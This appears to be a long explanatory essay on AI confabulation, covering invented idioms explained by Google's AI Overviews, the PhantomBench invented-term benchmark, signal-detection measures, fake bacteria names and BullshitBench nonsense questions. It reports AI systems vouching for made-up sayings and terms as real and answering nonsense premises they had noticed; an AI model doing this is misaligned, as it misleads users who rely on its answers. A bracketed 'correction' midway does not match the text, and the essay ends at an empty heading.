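# Whether reasoning models' confident explanations of unfamiliar terms reflect knowledge or confabulation

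## What it means to know a term, and an invented saying explained as real

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from large collections of text and store what they learn as numerical weights. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from those weights alone, without a web search or a document to read from. A model has plenty of this knowledge about a common word, but may have none about a minor official of the 1800s or a term coined this morning. It often produces an explanation anyway, in the same fluent, assured prose. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer, saying that it does not know, or replying that the thing does not seem to exist. Training can discourage abstention by rewarding a guess more than a non-answer.

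Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A model can reach an answer one way and describe another in its trace, so the trace may not show where the answer came from, even though it reads as if it does. A confident explanation of an unfamiliar term, even with a trace, may therefore come from a stored fact, be a good guess from the wording, or have little basis.

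### The badger search

In April 2025 people found an easy way to see this happen. They typed a made-up phrase into Google, followed by the word "meaning", and read the AI Overview, the summary that Google's Gemini model writes at the top of the results page. Tangermann's *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice* credits the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios with noticing the effect first, in a post on Threads. The most widely shared example came from Greg Jenner, a public historian. According to Prone's *Badger-licking test proves AI is not as smart as it’s cracked up*, he made up the saying "You can't lick a badger twice" for the purpose. Google's AI Overview explained it as an idiom meaning that you can't "trick or deceive someone a second time" once they have fallen for it.

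Other people's invented phrases got similar explanations. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the feature explained "You can't open a peanut butter jar with two left feet" as a saying about tasks that need skill or dexterity, and "Rope won't pull a dead fish" as one about the limits of force. The programmer Simon Willison invented "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a one-sentence meaning, an explanation of the swan as a symbol of something small and harmless and the hurricane as something overwhelming, and a moral about accepting what we can't control. The two accompanying links led to articles about "black swans", the business term for rare and drastic events, and one of those articles concerned Hurricane Milton.

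In a reply printed in Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google blamed the searches. It said that when people enter nonsense or a "false premise", its systems look for the most relevant results in the little web content that exists, and sometimes also show an overview to give helpful context. Google called these gaps in web content "data voids" and said it had rolled out improvements to keep overviews from appearing in such cases. It had given much the same explanation a year earlier in *AI Overviews*, a company post of May 2024, where the embarrassing query was "How many rocks should I eat?" and nonsensical queries were listed among the things the feature needed to handle better. The badger saying is hard for a nonsense filter to catch, though, because it is a short, grammatical sentence shaped exactly like a proverb, and its only fault is that nobody had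 ever said it.

There is little evidence of how Google's AI Overviews now respond to invented sayings. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, showed in October 2026 that overviews still appear when Google finds no matching page. For a random string of characters, the reply was that the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input", which is a sensible kind of abstention. But a random string is the easy case because it offers nothing to interpret, so the result doesn't show how an overview would treat a newly invented proverb. Overviews can also mishandle ordinary phrases. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" in June and got a conversational reply, friendly enough that the user described it as flirting, instead of a lookup of the words.

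All of these examples are AI Overviews, search summaries that Google displays without showing a reasoning trace. Readers saw only the finished text and some links, so any account of how Google's system produced the text is inference.

### Four sources of an explanation

The simplest source of an explanation is recall. Many texts explain "steal someone's thunder", and a model trained on them can repeat the meaning. It would have to rely on them, since no one could work out from "steal" and "thunder" that the phrase means taking the credit or attention due to another person. Opaque idioms are useful here because it is hard to explain one correctly without having seen an explanation before.

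The badger saying is different, because its words do most of the work. To lick an opponent is old informal English for beating one. "Twice" brings in a familiar pattern, that of "once bitten, twice shy" and "fool me once", in which the first experience changes the second. Put them together and the result is roughly that an opponent who has lost to you once will be ready for you next time. A person who had never seen the sentence could get there in a few seconds, with no knowledge of badgers or folklore. That is inference from wording and context. The features it feeds on are surface cues: a familiar word, a suffix, a sentence pattern or some surrounding jargon that permits a plausible guess about a thing one knows nothing of. (Google's version speaks of tricking and not of beating, which may show the pull of "fool me once". Without access to the model that is only a guess.)

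Text found by search is another possible source of an explanation, but the overviews' citations were misleading. For SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, reporters at the news outlet Straight Arrow searched for "milk the thunder meaning". The overview cited a language school's article on odd English phrases. The article exists, but it explains "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" separately and never mentions milking thunder. When the reporters repeated the search later, Google pointed to completely different sources. Willison's swan links similarly lead to pages that share a word or two with the saying but don't contain it. A citation is good evidence that an explanation came from search only if somebody opens the page and finds the claim there.

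The remaining case is invention, meaning content that neither memory, nor the words themselves, nor any page supports. When Wilson-Anastasios asked about "peanut butter platform heels", the answer was that the phrase refers to a "scientific experiment" in which peanut butter was used to demonstrate how diamonds form under high pressure. Even if someone has done such an experiment, the phrase does not refer to it, and nothing in the words "platform heels" suggests one.

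A single answer can draw on several of these at once. Tangermann also reproduces an overview for "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage", most of which is reasonable advice on rabbit care: rabbits keep themselves clean, and bathing stresses them and strips oils from their fur. The model may have stored those facts or found them on a page, but it had no such source for its claim that the saying is a humorous way of expressing them. So whether an explanation reflects knowledge often has to be judged separately for each statement in it.

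Repeating the question gives weak evidence of whether a model knows a saying. Tangermann shows two overviews for "the bicycle eats first", one about eating enough carbohydrates to support one's cycling and one about learning balance before more complex skills. A stored meaning would be unlikely to vary that much. Agreement between answers is harder to interpret, because guesses will also agree when the wording allows only one natural reading, as the badger saying's nearly does.

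### Interpreting a phrase and vouching for it

The overview's answer was false because it opened by calling the phrase an idiom, implying that English speakers use it and share an understanding of it. The same reading would have been defensible if the overview had said, "This does not seem to be an established saying, but it could mean that you can't fool the same person twice." Interpreting a phrase means saying what the words could reasonably convey, while vouching for it means asserting that it exists, that people use it, or that it came from somewhere. An interpretation of an invented phrase can be clumsy or apt, but there is no established meaning for it to get wrong, whereas the claim that the phrase is established can be false.

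The wording of the search invites the second kind of claim, because typing "meaning" after a phrase assumes that the phrase has one. Laptop Mag's *Google's AI Overview is hallucinating again, this time with hilarious fake idioms* told readers who wanted a laugh that "explanation" and "backstory" work too. "Backstory" is riskier because it assumes the phrase has an origin, which a model can't work out from words like "lick" and "twice". To answer honestly, the model has to reject that assumption rather than cooperate by supplying a story.

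Engadget granted that the badger reading "sounds like a logical attempt to explain the idiom" and located the failure in the assumption that the question concerned an established phrase. That seems right, since it is hard to think of a better gloss for those words. But this partial defence of the overviews covers only the gloss, not the claim that the phrase is an idiom, and some glosses don't deserve it. For Engadget's "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that the fish is a golf ball, because of its shape. Treating an invented saying as real also matters because people who type a half-remembered saying into Google often want to find out whether it is real. Android Authority noticed that the same results page reported no match for the exact string, which was a reason for doubt, but this appeared a little below the confident explanation.

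Confabulation is easier to defend in translation, because a translator has to write something even when no official term exists, and a well-formed new word may be the best option. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of machine translation into Irish, calls new words that fill such gaps "good confabulations" if they follow the rules of Irish word formation. The larger of the two GPT-4 models it tested produced three. The smaller model, however, translated the engineering term "bending moments" as *laigeas*, which looks like a proper Irish word but contains no unit of meaning. A reader with little Irish could not tell which kind of invented word was useful, and would probably take both for standard vocabulary.

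Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-Hallu*, tested whether models accept invented sayings as real, separately from whether they explain them. They prepared 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. Some fakes changed one word of a real saying, such as replacing "moon" with "sun" in "The moon won't stay behind the clouds." Others reversed a proverb's meaning, copied only its grammatical structure, or added rituals and historical figures to a new sentence. Six models, most of them from 2025, answered two yes-or-no questions about each fake, one asking whether it was real and the other whether it was fake. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accepted 2.5% of the fakes under one wording and 39.5% under the other. The figures were 7.5% and 21.5% for GPT-4.1, and 72% and 94.5% for Gemma3-27B.

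The main text links the higher rates to the question "Is this fake?", but the appendix prints the two prompts under the opposite labels, so it is unclear which wording produced them. Either way, a model that simply tended to answer "yes", or to answer "no", would show this kind of gap.

[Correction to two garbled sentences above: the last one should read "The other results are more telling still." In the paragraph on Engadget's defence, the sentence beginning "That seems right" should read "That seems right: given the words, it is hard to think of a better gloss."]

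Averaged over both wordings, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B each accepted about 21% of the fake sayings. But when Hosseini and colleagues supplied a meaning and asked for a real Persian saying to match it, DeepSeek-R1 found a correct one nearly half the time and Qwen3-235B in 7% to 10% of cases. Every item in the detection test was fake, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. A model's success at rejecting fake sayings, though desirable, is therefore poor evidence that it knows real ones.

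### Why "confabulation"

The usual word for a confident false answer is "hallucination", and many studies keep it in the names of their measures. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", which in the clinic means false memories that fill gaps in real ones, most often in people with severe memory loss from conditions such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that these patients typically believe what they say, so they are not lying. Clinicians can also provoke a confabulation. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes this as asking a person a question they can't answer and getting an answer anyway,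 which is very nearly what happened in Jenner's search.

The word "confabulation" fits the behaviour but should not be taken to imply more. *Confabulation* (2024) treats both terms as humanising analogies, and de Boer and colleagues say that models resemble confabulating people in filling gaps, though the mechanisms are quite different. They exclude a model that repeats an error from its training data, because it is misinformed and has no gap to fill. The badger saying may be moving into another category, because news outlets have quoted it so often that a model with newer training data could recall the whole affair. That makes the phrase a much worse test than it was when Jenner typed it.

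Researchers also disagree on the technical meaning of "confabulation". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Its example is a model that sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would call this case a "semantic illusion" because the model gives the right answer on some attempts. They define a confabulation as an error that no rewording corrects and that the model never hedges. Their definition is closer to the plain sense of the word, a fluent answer given as fact where the model has no knowledge.

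Their test is a first attempt to detect knowledge from outside the model. They reword a question without adding hints, vary the instructions and the randomness of the output, and count the knowledge as accessible if any version produces the correct answer. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. The test distinguishes facts that one phrasing failed to elicit from facts that no phrasing elicits. It is less good at telling recall from a lucky or well-founded guess. Among the questions that a model first got wrong and then got right, the median success rate across rewordings was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A model could also pass by working out a term's meaning from its parts, without remembering the term.

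A model can't recall facts about an invented term, because no text could have taught it any, and researchers have tested models on tens of thousands of such terms. An explanation of a real but obscure term could come from recall, inference, search text or invention, and the wording is often identical whichever it was. What evidence would show which of them produced a given answer?

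## Sixty thousand invented terms: the PhantomBench experiment

Invented terms rule out recall, but they have to sound real without existing, and a test needs enough of them that the result doesn't depend on a few odd phrases. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 such terms and tested 21 language models on all or part of the collection.

### Making the terms

PhantomBench built its invented terms from real vocabulary. For technical terms, a program cut words near a common prefix or suffix and joined the front of one to the back of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with real or blended words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Many of the resulting terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "urodynamic carotid stenosis", contain no blended words, only ordinary medical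 words in unusual combinations.

The collection also includes invented names of particular events, works or places, which the paper calls entities. To make them, the program took a common pattern from real names, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", and added rarer words from other names of the same kind. This produced "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The paper's category counts give 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities, and more than four fifths of the terms come from medical lists.

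To check that a phrase was new, Jung and Gonen searched for it in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried four patterns of capital letters and discarded any phrase with even one exact match. They acknowledge that this strict filter can't prove a term doesn't exist, because Dolma stops in 2023 and can miss real terms. An earlier benchmark, *HalluLens* (2025), had asked language models to brainstorm some of its fictional names and found that models often recognised their own inventions as fake, a problem that mechanical recombination avoids.

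Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of 50 terms for plausibility on a five-point scale. Invented terms averaged 3.89 and rare real terms 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the invented terms are as plausible as real ones, because the sample was small and the raters' agreement on plausibility was barely better than chance. Invented entities scored clearly lower than real ones on specificity, 2.64 against 3.62. Some are also odd, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", which a model could reject without knowing anything about sporting events.

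### What counts as a hallucination

The main questions were of four kinds: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it originated or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each answer and judged whether it abstained. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of answers that do not abstain:

hallucination rate = answers that do not abstain ÷ all answers

Abstention here includes admitting ignorance, objecting to the question, asking for context and answering a corrected version of the question. Four people labelled 120 answers to check the judge, and its labels passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human annotator.

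The judge's instructions roughly distinguish interpreting a phrase from vouching for it. If a model replies that a term "seems to be" a combination of two words and might mean such-and-such, that counts as abstention, but the same guess without the hedge counts as hallucination. This rule makes sense for "urodynamic carotid stenosis", since urodynamics concerns the flow of urine and the carotid arteries are in the neck. It is harsher for "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase would take it to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug, and a colleague who used it would probably mean that. The hallucination rate for meaning questions therefore includes some reasonable, if overconfident, inferences as well as inventions.

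In another respect the rate is too lenient, because a model can correctly abstain on the term in the question and still confabulate about something related. Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions themselves and found false claims of this kind in 11.

### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

The question "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the term has a meaning, just as the searches for invented sayings presupposed that the sayings had one. "Does the term 'entermolecule chemistry' actually exist?" presupposes very little, and "no" is a normal answer.

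GPT-OSS-20B is a small reasoning model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. At low effort, it failed on 4% of the questions about whether an invented term exists and 55% of the questions about what an invented term means. The figures below come from a subset of 1,060 terms, about half of them medical and half scientific, with a few from law.

| Hallucination rate on invented terms (%) | Exists? | Means? | When? | Where? |
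|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2 | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 33 | 21 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 55 | 32 | 44 |
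| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |

(DeepSeek-R1 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. It is not the full DeepSeek-R1 from the test of fake Persian sayings.)

The bottom six rows show the small models that Jung and Gonen treat as ordinary and non-reasoning. These models also did worse when asked what a term meant than when asked whether it existed, usually by a factor of two or three. The factor was more than twelve for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a reasoning model may explain an invented term as real even though it would have denied that the term exists if asked directly. Inability to spot the invented term can't fully account for such an explanation.

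Presupposition is only part of the explanation, though, because "when" and "where" questions also assume that the thing exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave dates for only 2% of the invented terms but explained 35% of them, probably because the words of a term suggest a meaning but not a year. Jung and Gonen similarly suggest that a date or place has to be more specific than a meaning. Neither explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B very well, since at low effort it did worst on places. However, some of the place questions are loosely worded. One asks where the term is "commonly used", and a model could answer "in biochemistry" from the wording alone.

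For invented entities, the gap disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 29% as real and explained 29%. GPT-OSS-20B at low effort still had a gap, accepting 5% as real but explaining 62%.

### Reasoning effort and model size

The table is weak evidence for Jung and Gonen's conclusion that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. GPT-OSS-20B has no counterpart without reasoning training, and the test did not include the original Qwen model that DeepSeek-R1 32B is based on. The ordinary models also vary from 9% to 87% on meaning, and both reasoning models fall within that range. The two groups are not clearly separated either, because the paper lists neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen 3 as a reasoning model, even though both can write reasoning traces.

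*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by testing models with their thinking modes on and off. On short questions about obscure or made-up things, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking on, especially when the thing was real but little known. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, found that reasoning training reduced abstention, but given the GPT-5.2 result, we can't assume this is true of every reasoning model.

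Within GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning seemed to help. Medium effort had a lower hallucination rate than low effort on every kind of question. But the rates count only finished answers, and at medium effort many reasoning traces ran past the length limit first. About 80% of answers about a term's meaning finished, but only 25% of those about place did. If every unfinished answer were counted as a hallucination, the medium-effort rate for meaning would be about 53%, still slightly below the 55% at low effort. For place it would be about 86%, well above the 73% at low effort, so the apparent improvement there could be due to which answers finished. At high effort fewer than 4% of the meaning answers finished, and Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

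One proposed explanation for why extra reasoning may help is that it helps models recall stored facts. This explanation fits invented terms slightly awkwardly, because no facts about them exist. Recall could still help indirectly if a longer reasoning trace brings up related real terms and the model detects that the term in the question is not among them.

Larger models weren't reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on the meaning of invented terms fell from 23% for the smallest model to 8% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 14% for the largest, at 32 billion. On the locations of invented entities, the rate rose from 16% to 43% between the same two larger models. Llama's rate on meaning rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion, but two sizes are too few to show where the rise began. Larger models may have more related material from which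 to build an explanation, but differences in training could also produce the rise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated less than the general version on medical terms (47% against 90%), but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more than the general version on legal terms (90% against 64%).

All of these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The difference between "whether" questions and "what" questions is more useful, because anyone can test for it on a newer model with the same terms.

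### Invented terms as a proxy for rare ones

People will ask models about rare diseases and obscure statutes, where checking the answers is slow and expensive. Invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" would be a cheap substitute for testing if models responded to them as they do to obscure real terms.

To test this, Jung and Gonen collected rare real terms and entities, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types, and two item types (terms and entities), the correlation between the abstention rates on invented items and on rare real ones was 0.755. With common items, which appear at least 500 times, it was only 0.322.

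This is decent evidence that a model that often explains invented terms will also often attempt rare real ones, but it is weaker than it may sound. Some models are generally more cautious than others, which would produce part of the correlation by itself. The eight models also did not include GPT-OSS-20B or DeepSeek-R1 32B. An attempt at a rare real term may be correct, unlike an attempt at an invented one, so the correlation concerns willingness to answer rather than accuracy.

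Hallucination rates on invented terms and on rare real ones can also rise and fall together while one stays well above the other. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask models about made-up artworks and papers and about little-known real ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more on the made-up items. The proposed reason is that a little-known real thing has usually left some trace in the training data, enough for a model to attempt a guess and occasionally be right. If so, a model's hallucination rate on invented terms could understate its rate on rare real ones.

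### Why the test needs real terms too

As with the fake Persian sayings, a model could get a perfect score on PhantomBench by rejecting everything. Jung and Gonen found that the models that did best on the invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. The existence questions have the same problem. When GPT-OSS-20B denies that 96% of invented terms exist, it may recognise that they are unfamiliar, or it may just tend to deny that terms exist.

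Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with nonexistent items, and treated any claimed familiarity as a distortion. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues argued that a list of only invented items misses half the information. Their questionnaire has 150 names and terms in ten categories, from physical sciences to consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and three plausible invented ones, called foils, and people rate their familiarity with every item from 0 to 6.

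Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know a foil is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, combines the two rates into one measure of accuracy:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The measure d′ is based on the idea that every item produces some feeling of familiarity, usually stronger for real items, and that people say yes when that feeling passes their own threshold. If the feelings for real and invented items follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks. A lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

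Suppose one model claims to know 90% of real terms and 60% of invented ones. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. A second model claims 60% of the real terms and 10% of the invented ones, which gives 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. The first looks more knowledgeable on real terms alone, but the second is better at telling real terms from invented ones. A third model that claims 10% of each has the same false-alarm rate as the second and a d′ of zero. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% needs a small adjustment first, because z is then infinite.)

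Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, applied the formula to a related task with real trivia questions. They asked models whether they knew an answer and, separately, asked for the answer. A "yes" counted as a hit if the model got the question right and as a false alarm if it got it wrong. Of the three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement, at 91%, but the lowest d′, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It said yes 96% of the time and answered 93% of the questions correctly, so saying yes every time would have raised its raw agreement to 93%.

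The over-claiming method is less well supported as a test of character. Paulhus and colleagues also calculate a bias score, which measures how readily a person claims familiarity, and use it as an index of self-enhancement. Ludeke and Makransky's *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* tested 704 adults and found minimal support for using the questionnaire to detect people who misrepresent themselves. That is a good reason not to call a model with many false alarms boastful, but it doesn't undermine the use of d′ to measure how well a model separates real terms from invented ones.

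A typical foil in the questionnaire is "choraline", which sounds like chlorine. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT scored perfectly on the questionnaire the first two times, after which the researchers stopped using it. But the questionnaire asks only whether a term is familiar, which is close to asking whether the thing exists, and PhantomBench suggests that this is the easy version of the test.

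A high d′ doesn't show that a model can explain the real terms correctly, since it may recognise a name and still confabulate the details. The foils also have to be as plausible as the real items. If they are vaguer or clumsier, as the invented entities in PhantomBench seem to be, a model can tell them apart by style alone.

### Invented bacteria

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller microbiology test that does include real items. They made up 200 species names in four sets of 50. The first set used English word pairs such as "Amber Field", and the second used invented Latin-looking names such as *Solispira lumina*. The third attached an invented species name to a real genus, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*, and the fourth attached a real species name to an invented genus. They asked 57 models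 to rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real or they had no information.

Across all models, 33.6% of replies claimed at least some knowledge. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%. Many of these claims were mild. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a project page by the same researchers, reports that the weakest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in about 65% of replies, and the frontier models in at most 0.5%. Allowing models to answer "NA" did not always prevent false claims. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model claimed knowledge of 98% of the names without that option and 97.5% with it, and fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge.

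GPT-5-nano's near-perfect record on invented names is partly due to general caution. When Münch and colleagues gave 22 of the models 3,884 well-documented real species, GPT-5-nano answered "NA" for about twice as many as most other models did. The models' ratings of their own knowledge of real species were only modestly informative. Models assigned traits with 79.7% accuracy where they had rated their knowledge extensive and 72.6% where they had rated it limited, averaged so that rare traits count as much as common ones.

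GPT-5's low rate is still hard to reconcile with any broad claim that reasoning models can't recognise an invented name. But the prompt told the models that a name might not be real and asked only for a rating. GPT-OSS-20B also did well when the question allowed it to answer "no", but failed when the question assumed the term was real. To learn whether GPT-5 has the same weakness, someone would have to ask it a question that makes the same assumption, such as where *Solispira lumina* lives.

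## Nonsense questions in professional vocabulary: BullshitBench

Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks language models by users' votes, built BullshitBench early in 2026. Jung and Gonen used invented terms, but Gostev's test uses words familiar to models. Each question uses a profession's vocabulary to ask about a method or connection that there is no reason to believe in. The current version has 100 questions. Gostev's GitHub project page, *BullshitBench v2*, lists 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics.

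### Why the questions sound answerable

A news item on the results, *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, quotes one of the finance questions. It asks how much of the variance in a company's quarterly EBITDA comes from the font weight of its invoice templates and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. (EBITDA is a common measure of profit: earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Font weight is how bold the type is.)

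Nearly every phrase in this question is a surface cue. Accountants do split a change in profit among causes such as prices and sales volumes, so a model has probably seen many answers of the required shape. The word "versus" implies that font weight and colour palette both have some effect, and that only their shares need working out. A model could also give a plausible explanation, that customers find bolder invoices easier to read and pay them sooner. But faster payment would barely change EBITDA, which normally counts a sale when the company makes it, regardless of when the money arrives. A model that can define EBITDA has probably learned this too, but nothing in the question prompts it to use the fact.

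Strictly speaking, the invoice question does have a meaning, because a company could vary its fonts at random and compare the profits. It would almost certainly find no measurable effect. Other questions have less meaning. Blogger Ashita Orbis's essay *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* gives the example of "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases. The pylorus is the outlet of the stomach, and it isn't clear what anyone would measure in a database to find its resonance.

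At least one question is arguably not nonsense. In the conference talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) discusses a question about how much of the variance in a team's software release frequency to attribute to the code's indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini said the question didn't strictly make sense, but called both features "strong proxy variables" for things like engineering culture. Gostev treats Gemini's answer as going along with nonsense. The word "strong" is certainly unsupported. But indentation habits differ between programming languages, and teams using different languages may release at different rates, so indentation could correlate with release frequency even if it had no effect on it.

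Gostev used 13 techniques to construct the questions. The project page gives four examples: a plausible nonexistent framework, a misapplied mechanism, nested nonsense and a "specificity trap". Judging by the labels, a misapplied mechanism is a real process moved to a field where it can't operate, as with the stomach and the database. A specificity trap presumably adds precise detail to make a baseless question look carefully thought out.

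### Three judges and three grades

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every answer. An answer earns 2 points (green) for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 point (amber) for raising a problem but engaging with the premise anyway, and 0 points (red) for treating the question as valid. The final score is the mean of the three grades, but the headline figure is the share of questions that get clear pushback, which excludes amber answers.

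The judges are told that each question's premise is nonsensical, so they only have to decide whether the answer makes that clear to the user. This is much easier than noticing the nonsense unprompted, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may still be a reasonable judge even though it clearly rejects only 37% of the questions when it answers them itself.

Gostev says he read many of the answers and thinks the automatic grading works. Ashita Orbis checked it more formally in *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, using 8,000 published answers. The judges disagreed on 30% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.796 when calculated for ordered grades, just under the usual standard of 0.8. That is enough agreement to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

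The Claude judge graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, by 0.045 points on the two-point scale. GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the others did. Judges favouring their own developer's models therefore doesn't explain why Claude came first.

### Scores by model family

Arena's early-2026 results cover 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

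| Developer | Model | Clear pushback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2 |

Earlier Claude models were already ahead of the field, but Anthropic's lead grew large only recently. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, and the large rise came with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Arena lists at both 74% and 79%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* also dates the change to late 2025, before which models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time. Arena says that OpenAI's and Google's models haven't improved much over the generations. That understates OpenAI's rise from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4, but it is more accurate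 for Google, whose models reached 48% and then fell to 37%.

These figures predate the strongest models of late 2026. Gostev has since extended the list to 156 configurations, but not every newer model did better. The chat version of GPT-5.5, added on 7 May 2026, clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its headline score is lower than GPT-5.4's, although it at least partly challenged 73 of the 100 questions.

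Size doesn't explain much of the variation. Arena reports that larger models tend to do better, but Gostev said in his talk that he saw no clear pattern among the open models and called the result inconclusive. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored six times as high as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion. Arena suggests that developers can train models to reject nonsense, and the jump in scores within Anthropic's own models fits that. Training on another model's outputs may not be enough, though. Ashita Orbis found that models from companies that Anthropic says trained on Claude's outputs averaged 0.646 out of 2, against 0.656 for unrelated models.

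### What more reasoning did

Arena concludes that extended reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic. Ashita Orbis made 25 comparisons, each between two reasoning levels of the same model. More reasoning raised the score in 8 comparisons, mostly of Anthropic, Qwen and Grok models. It lowered the score in 11, mostly of models from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), and made no significant difference in 6.

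With more reasoning, average scores changed by +0.043 points for Anthropic's models, −0.088 for OpenAI's, −0.098 for Google's and −0.273 for Moonshot's. With 100 questions, one answer moving between red and green changes the average by 0.02. The changes are therefore equivalent to about two answers improving from red to green for Anthropic, and about four falling from green to red for OpenAI, five for Google and fourteen for Moonshot. The data contain only one answer per question from each configuration, so a difference of two to five answers could easily be noise. It is safer to conclude that reasoning doesn't reliably help than that it generally hurts.

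Gostev also read many of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces. He found that they often contained a single line questioning the premise, followed by some 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem. Even when the model returned to the doubt at the end, it still tried to offer some solution. Gostev guesses, but says he can't confirm, that developers train models so heavily to complete tasks that the models seldom learn when not to attempt one. If these traces are a fair guide to the model's reasoning, GPT-5.4 often detected that something was wrong and answered anyway.

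### Detecting nonsense and refusing to play along

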